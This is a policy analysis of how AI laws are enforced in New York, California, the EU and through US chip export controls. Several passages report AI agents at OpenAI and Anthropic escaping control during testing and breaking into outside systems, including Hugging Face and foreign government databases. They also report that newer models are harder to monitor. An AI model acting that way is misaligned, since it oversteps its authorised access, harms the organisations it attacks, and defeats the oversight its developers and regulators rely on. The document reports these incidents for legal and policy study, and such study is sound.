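New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the new office's staff should be able to learn from experienced examiners, although the office will not have a bank examiner's power to revoke a licence.

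Illinois's law addresses the verification problem most directly, because an outside evaluator can check whether a company is following its framework before anything goes wrong. The law will work only if the evaluators are independent and competent. Few organisations can test frontier models, so companies may end up choosing among a handful of evaluators they already know.

The three laws are similar, so compliance is cheaper because a company can write one framework for all of them. But a poorly drafted definition can also be copied from one law to another. If New York's 72-hour deadline applies to as narrow a set of events as California's, the state will get reports faster, but only of incidents that rarely happen.

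### The first year of SB 53

Developers began publishing compliance documents before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond what the law requires. This sensibly separates legal duties from ambitions, but the most demanding promises may not be enforceable under SB 53. The pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, was part of the voluntary policy.

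The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a lack of reports means the models are safe, the definition is too narrow or companies are ignoring the law.

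In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues judged the law to be "a critical first step". They concluded that California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. They expect the state's current decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should read first, to shape its policy for years.

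Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, works at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of its writers, joined the Office of Emergency Services. The report recommends more oversight than SB 53 provides, so these moves don't discredit it. They show that few people have the relevant expertise and that the state can recruit some of them.

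### California v. OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. The title page of the California Department of Justice complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. For the fraud claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that a particular customer relied on them or lost money. OpenAI had said it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. California alleges that the company removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and in the weeks before the attack missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI could argue that its statements described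 general aims, or that people do not choose a chatbot because of how its maker runs internal tests. Its records will matter a great deal, because a general assurance looks worse if managers knew at the time that it was untrue.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Polluted rivers are the traditional example, but in 2017 a California appeals court held three manufacturers responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product.

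The case against OpenAI differs from both because the state objects to how the company tests its models, not to a product it sold. In that respect it resembles a case against a factory whose dangerous work affects its neighbours. California still has to show that the danger extends well beyond the organisations the agents attacked, and it argues that the danger reaches any computer or network connected to the internet. Its evidence includes attacks on foreign government databases that held health information, and more than 80 admitted losses of control. A judge might accept that this is a continuing danger to the public, or might see only separate intrusions and a prediction of worse ones.

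Bonta seeks an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the allegedly risky practices, and civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law caps these penalties at $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but judges can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had committed a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

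OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out and points to stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, Boone reports. Other labs have had similar incidents. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the industry's standards, but it does little to answer the claim that the company misled people about those precautions.

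Under the older laws, Bonta did not have to fit the break-in into SB 53's definition of an incident, and he could seek a court order as well as money. The complaint, however, presents the choice of older laws as a matter of principle. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its statement that OpenAI's technology may be new but California's bans on harmful and deceptive conduct are not. SB 53 could still become relevant, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework, the same facts might support a claim under both laws.

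### Other suits against developers

Florida had sued five months earlier over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged conduct, and up to $10,000 per violation. The Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". If the court did so, executives would have a personal incentive to comply that a corporate fine does not create.

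At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurts children when California sued, according to Boone. Others have used the cheaper method of jointly demanding information about the July incident, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. Joint action lets states share the cost of experts and makes it harder for a company to wear down one office at a time. None of the state suits has reached trial.

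On 12 November 2026, four non-profit organisations asked a San Francisco court to halt the further development of frontier AI (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus suggesting that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings help protect a company from claims by its investors, but the suit uses them as evidence that the company knowingly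 endangers the public.

The non-profits face legal obstacles that Bonta does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property. The non-profits may meet this test, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can do so by spending its own resources to counter a harmful practice. Their request to halt development at five of the world's largest AI developers is a bigger problem. California judges can decline to issue orders under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and this order surely would. The case is less than a month old, and it seems more likely to produce a fight over what the companies must disclose than a halt to development.

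### The federal attempt to displace state law

The Trump administration wants a single national policy and has tried to remove state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The California Attorney General wrote several letters against it, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same aim without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law only if Congress has legislated or an agency has acted within powers that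 Congress gave it. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that each state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal law.

Its broadest argument concerns trade between the states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden trade excessively. A developer that trains a model in Texas for users everywhere may have to follow California's rules, and complying with 50 different sets of rules could be expensive. The states reply that their laws treat local and outside companies alike. They can cite a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The California and New York laws are also very similar, which weakens the claim that developers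 face conflicting demands.

Free speech may be a more promising argument against disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, because the law forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could likewise object to having to disclose its views on catastrophic risk. California would reply that it only requires factual information about a commercial product, as food labeling laws do. But a safety framework contains both facts and judgments, so a court might uphold some of SB 53's duties and strike down others.

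xAI has tested these arguments against AB 2013, the California law on disclosing training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argues that the law compels speech. It also argues that publishing trade secrets amounts to the state taking its property without compensation, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The property argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets.

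The federal campaign has had limited results so far. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one before the court ruled. The threat of litigation can therefore change a state's policy without a judgment. But Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order, Illinois passed its law the following year, and SB 53 remains in force.

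Congress could still override state AI laws by statute, but suits like California's against OpenAI might survive. Bonta based that suit on consumer protection and nuisance law, the part of state law that is hardest for the federal government to displace. The 2025 proposal, for example, largely exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else.

### What lawsuits can enforce

A lawsuit's greatest advantage over a disclosure law may be that a court can make a company hand over its records. Once a case gets past the early motions, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry in the 1990s brought out millions of pages of company records, which researchers and other governments still use. California might similarly learn what OpenAI's managers knew about the agents before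 July. A developer's published documents can also help a plaintiff. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI's detailed accounts of how it shapes a model's answers will be hard to reconcile with any claim that the company is a neutral platform.

A court order can also be more specific than SB 53. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test systems, keep certain monitoring on and pay for an independent inspector. Many such orders come from settlements, which let the company help write terms it can carry out.

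The main weakness of lawsuits is delay. Local governments in California began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The pelvic mesh case took nearly seven years. Bonta filed quickly, within four months of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI could release several generations of models before a trial. He can seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime, but he would have to persuade a judge that the state is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than an injunction. Even a fast judgment would come after the break-in, and compensation and penalties would be a poor substitute for preventing an accident on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

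Judges may also set technical policy for a whole industry on the basis of one dispute. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide asked the court to order age verification, among other measures. *For All Issues So Triable*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the complaint well reasoned but says its demands amount to public policy. A regulator can consult widely and revise a rule every year, while a judge hears mainly from the two sides and binds only the defendant. OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some force, because an order against it would leave its competitors free to test models as they liked.

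California has moved much faster where a company needs its permission. In November 2026, after a series of traffic violations, the state's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo to take its driverless cars off freeways immediately, as Lansing recounts. The department did not have to sue, because Waymo needs a permit to operate. Waymo complied and also withdrew its cars from freeways in other states.

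The state briefly had similar leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. In exchange, OpenAI accepted conditions that included a safety committee that could halt a model's release. Neither state had to prove a breach or wait for a trial. But the July break-in happened during testing, before there was any release to halt, and by then OpenAI no longer needed the states' consent.

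## The European Union: rules for foreign companies

Most of the advanced AI models that Europeans use come from the United States and China, so the EU can't rely on its power over local companies. Its AI Act instead imposes duties on any company that places a model on the European market, which means supplying it there in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as Mistral, the leading French developer. EU law has long treated imported toys and machinery this way.

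The Act calls a company that places a model on the market a "provider". Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told the outlet.

All providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Commission guidance lists four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

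### The enforcement procedure

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This approach follows the enforcement pyramid, starting with persuasion and including the upper levels that SB 53 lacks.

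The formal procedure normally begins with a request for information. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer, even if the company has broken no other rule.

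If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. METR has somewhat similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

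The Commission can then ask for corrective measures, which the European Commission's *Article 93* lists in rising order of severity: comply with the rules, reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A company can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, whereas the White House Accord has no such legal force.

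The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and five years from the final decision to collect it, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

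If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach looks likely at first sight, the Commission can order a model kept off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The company then has to go to court to get the order lifted. In California, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge first.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. More than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission was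 ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply, Boursorama reported on 1 September in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Virkkunen first named recipients in October, in an interview carried by Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She identified OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. By then Anthropic had admitted that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, in a case much like the Hugging Face hack.

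The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first requests to advanced developers covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

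Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers.

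Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against Elon Musk's X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. But its powers do mean the Commission has to bargain less. It had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, and since August it has been able to compel such access.

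### The AI Office's staff

The AI safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a written reply that the unit has more than 40, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

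Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number. It campaigns for strong enforcement, but the shortage is plausible. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups complained in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so the Commission can't simply hire outsiders instead.

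In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and it called a special meeting of the panel in October on models that escape control. The panel can advise and warn, but its members have other jobs. The headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* suggests that the Commission is still recruiting staff.

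More staff would be cheap compared with the fines. If each employee cost €150,000 a year, a staff of 160 would cost €24 million, or 4% of the maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover. With 36 staff, the office can probably pursue OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that both companies have admitted, but it has little chance of finding breaches that nobody has reported.

### What Europe can take from a foreign company

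A fine can cost a company no more than the authorities can make it lose. Suppose the Commission fines a foreign developer an amount F. The developer can pay, or it can refuse and leave the European market. If it leaves, it loses the assets that European authorities can seize, A, and the profits it would have made in Europe in future, V. Ignoring damage to its reputation elsewhere, the most that Europe can cost it is

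min(F, A + V)

A company like Google has a lot to lose in Europe, where it has subsidiaries, data centres and hundreds of millions of users. If the developer in the earlier example, with €20 billion in turnover, makes €1 billion a year in profit in Europe, paying the maximum fine of €600 million is cheaper than giving up one year of that profit. It therefore cannot credibly threaten to leave, and its best defence is to contest the case.

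Losing access to a market for a few weeks can be enough to change a company's behaviour. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI had no office in Italy but wanted Italian users, and four weeks later it restored the service with an age check and clearer privacy information. By then it had also given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

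A company can also avoid the European rules by withholding a model. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models did not allow companies and individuals based in the EU to use the models directly, although they could still use products that others built on them. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones for several months over EU competition rules. Withholding or delaying products puts pressure on European governments, because their citizens and businesses go without them.

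Withholding a model from the EU is not a breach, and it may protect Europeans if the model is dangerous to its users. It does much less to protect them from people who use the model elsewhere. A model available only in the United States can still help someone attack a European hospital's computers, and the market rule gives the Commission no authority over the model.

The EU has least power over a company with no European assets or customers, because a fine of any size costs it almost nothing. The data protection fines on Clearview AI, the American facial recognition company, are the best available test of this.

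| Country | Fine on Clearview AI |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million (2023) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024), plus up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued |

None of these authorities has reported collecting any of the money. They can't easily collect it in the United States, because American courts have refused to enforce other countries' penal laws since the 1820s, and most state statutes on foreign judgments exclude fines. An EU fine on an AI developer would be hard to collect there for the same reasons.

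European authorities had some success against Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the service unlawfully, and the Dutch authority has warned that any Dutch organisation using it is breaking the law. These actions kept Clearview from building a European business but did not remove Europeans' faces from its database.

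The Chinese companies that received the Commission's requests could provide the first comparable case in AI. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. If a company ignores such an order, regulators have to turn to app stores and other businesses that carry its products.

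### The lessons of the GDPR

The main precedent for the AI Act is the GDPR, which has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover since 2018. It has changed how companies handle personal data, but regulators have been slow to impose the largest fines and even slower to collect them. Ireland, for example, has yet to collect billions of euros in fines.

Ireland matters because the data protection authority in the country of a company's European headquarters normally leads the case. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all chose Ireland, whose government depends heavily on the taxes and jobs they bring. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about the practice. The authority's draft decision had contained no fine, and it imposed one only after a board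 of European data protection authorities overruled it.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this with the GDPR's reliance on national authorities. A developer can't get more lenient enforcement by choosing where to put its headquarters, and no single government can protect an important local employer. The Commission should also find fines easier to collect, because no national court has to confirm its decisions, and a company that appeals against a large fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

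The Commission's competition cases can be very slow. It opened an investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. It fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel won its challenge to that fine in 2024. The AI Act gives Europe a better enforcer than the GDPR does, but companies will have the same opportunities to delay.

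### The Brussels effect

A European rule can lead a company to adopt the same standard worldwide, even though no other government requires it to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It happens when the European market is too valuable to leave, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and selling one version of a product everywhere costs less than making a separate version for Europe.

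AI meets the last condition only in part. A frontier training run is so expensive that no developer would repeat it for Europe alone, so a rule about how to train a model or test it for dangerous abilities will tend to affect users everywhere. A model's release is much easier to vary by country. A developer can delay it in Europe, switch off a feature there or add a European age check without changing anything elsewhere.

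There is some evidence of a Brussels effect among frontier developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, though Meta has refused, and a risk assessment under the code covers the same model that Americans use. The Commission says that non-signatories can expect more information requests, which gives companies a practical reason to sign. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, borrows the European idea of stricter duties for high-impact uses.

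It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused. OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and the code's drafters built on such documents, so in that respect the EU may have copied Californian companies. American states have also moved away from the European approach in other areas. In May, for example, Colorado replaced a discrimination law that resembled the EU's high-risk rules. Clearer evidence of EU influence would be a developer having to change a model worldwide because the Commission ordered it to, but that has not happened yet.

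### American objections and the delay of the high-risk rules

The US government objects to this kind of influence. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, and four European campaigners from entering the United States. According to The Next Web, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in July 2026 after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.

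The threats have a serious argument behind them. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is based on sales to Americans as well as Europeans, and a developer that changes a model to comply with EU rules also changes it for people who have no vote in the EU. European officials can reply that no company has to sell in Europe, and that foreign companies in the United States must follow American law too. The US government also applies its own sanctions and export controls far beyond its borders. The European reply is legally sound, but the United States could still impose a tariff that hurts European carmakers.

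The delay of another part of the AI Act suggests political pressure can work. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending package postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

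American pressure only partly explains the delay. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in 2025. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list. The same package added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The powers over general-purpose models also began on schedule, even though they affect large American developers most directly. Whether the Commission imposes a large fine on one of these developers while a tariff threat is in force will show more about how American pressure affects enforcement.

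### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act is hardest to apply to a model that a foreign company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the attacks as the first chance to see whether the Act covers models that escape before release.

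The Commission has a reasonable argument against OpenAI. The duty to assess systemic risk includes risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it owed the Commission a proper risk assessment. The company could reply that the exemption covers the tests, or that the Commission can't fine it for conduct in July, before the power to fine took effect.

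That argument fails if the company never offers the model in Europe. Virkkunen said in October that a company should not put a system it considers very dangerous on the market. A developer could follow that advice, keep its most capable model in California and use it to do research or build the next one, and the AI Act would probably not apply to that model. SB 53 at least requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use. The Commission can ask for similar information, and a company that sells other models in Europe may cooperate, but a company with no European business has little reason to answer.

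## Export controls: following chips across borders

A government with no power over a foreign developer may still control something the developer needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the longest-running attempt to enforce an AI rule abroad. The controls are meant to slow a military and economic rival, and they set no safety standards for models. But they are good evidence of how well a state can track a physical object after it leaves the country.

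The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its main measure of a chip is "total processing performance":

TPP = speed × bit length

A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with high performance for their area.

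The licence requirement stays with the chip. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys a server and sells it on to China, that sale also needs an American licence, even if neither party is American. The United States claims the same authority over chips made in Taiwan with American technology.

### What China may lawfully buy

| Chip | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200 | In practice the US government does not license sales to China |
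| H200, one generation older | BIS can grant licences case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there |
| H20, a weaker chip designed for China | Licence required since April 2025; the US eased its position that July, but China then restricted imports |
| Chips below the performance limits | Generally no licence needed |

Under terms dating from January 2026, an exporter selling H200 chips to China must show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, keep shipments below half of its American sales of the same chip, and have an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States. The government also takes 25% of the value through a tariff. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

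### From the licence to the courtroom

An exporter applies to BIS if a chip needs a licence for its destination. For most of the time since 2022, companies could ship to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, provided the buyer was not headquartered in China.

The seller has to check the buyer, and may not go ahead if it knows that someone will divert the goods to a forbidden destination or user. "Knowledge" here includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to look. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell them on to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that diversion happens further down this chain. He said the end users are hard to identify because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

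Every resale adds another company that has its own duty to check its buyer, and that company usually has much less to lose than Nvidia. Resellers in China break no local law by selling the chips there.

American officials may then visit the place where the server is supposed to be. They need the host government's consent, and a visit proves only where the server was that day. If they find a breach, BIS can impose a civil fine or the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

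Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most disputed case so far. Commerce Department investigators began examining it in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia points out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the public list of restricted buyers. Gioino (2026) explains in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that BIS had also not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a seller that it needs a licence for a particular customer.

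By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. California's attorney general has nevertheless issued a civil subpoena to Nvidia, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces Lawmakers Over China Chip Smuggling* (2026).

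If the government suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and never formally warned Nvidia, then Nvidia spent a year without the most useful information for checking its customer. That doesn't fully excuse Nvidia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and a customer of that size deserves a close look even without a warning. Huang could not tell a House committee what checks Nvidia had made.

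### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the most detailed public estimate. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. It estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's.

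The estimate combines reports by prosecutors and journalists of chips leaving lawful supply chains with evidence about the black market inside China.

For the first, Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro prosecution accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000. Some allegations may be false, and other smuggling never comes to light. A rough version of the calculation goes like this:

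- Count three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure, and all 30,000 or so from the other cases. That makes about 190,000.
- Take off a fifth for unreliable reporting, which leaves about 150,000.
- Assume that only a quarter of diversion comes to light, and multiply by four. The total is about 600,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which is an informed guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rough total falls to 190,000 if 80% of diversion is detected and rises to 1.5 million if only 10% is.

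For the second line of evidence, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a broker. This gives a median of about 700,000, with an even wider range.

The agreement between the two medians is only somewhat reassuring, because both methods rely heavily on newspaper investigations, both include some of the same deals, and the ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap.

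The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier reached a similar estimate for 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000, but Epoch took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other.

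Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on journalists finding a smuggler. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the common innocent causes of mismatched trade figures, such as goods passing through a free port or two countries valuing them differently. These figures cover only the route through Malaysia.

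### The prosecutions

Most of the people charged in the United States worked for small trading companies or server suppliers. Nobody has charged a chip designer.

| Defendants | Value | Main charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, an employee and a contractor | $2.5 billion of servers (alleged) | Conspiracy to break export controls and to smuggle | Indicted March 2026 |
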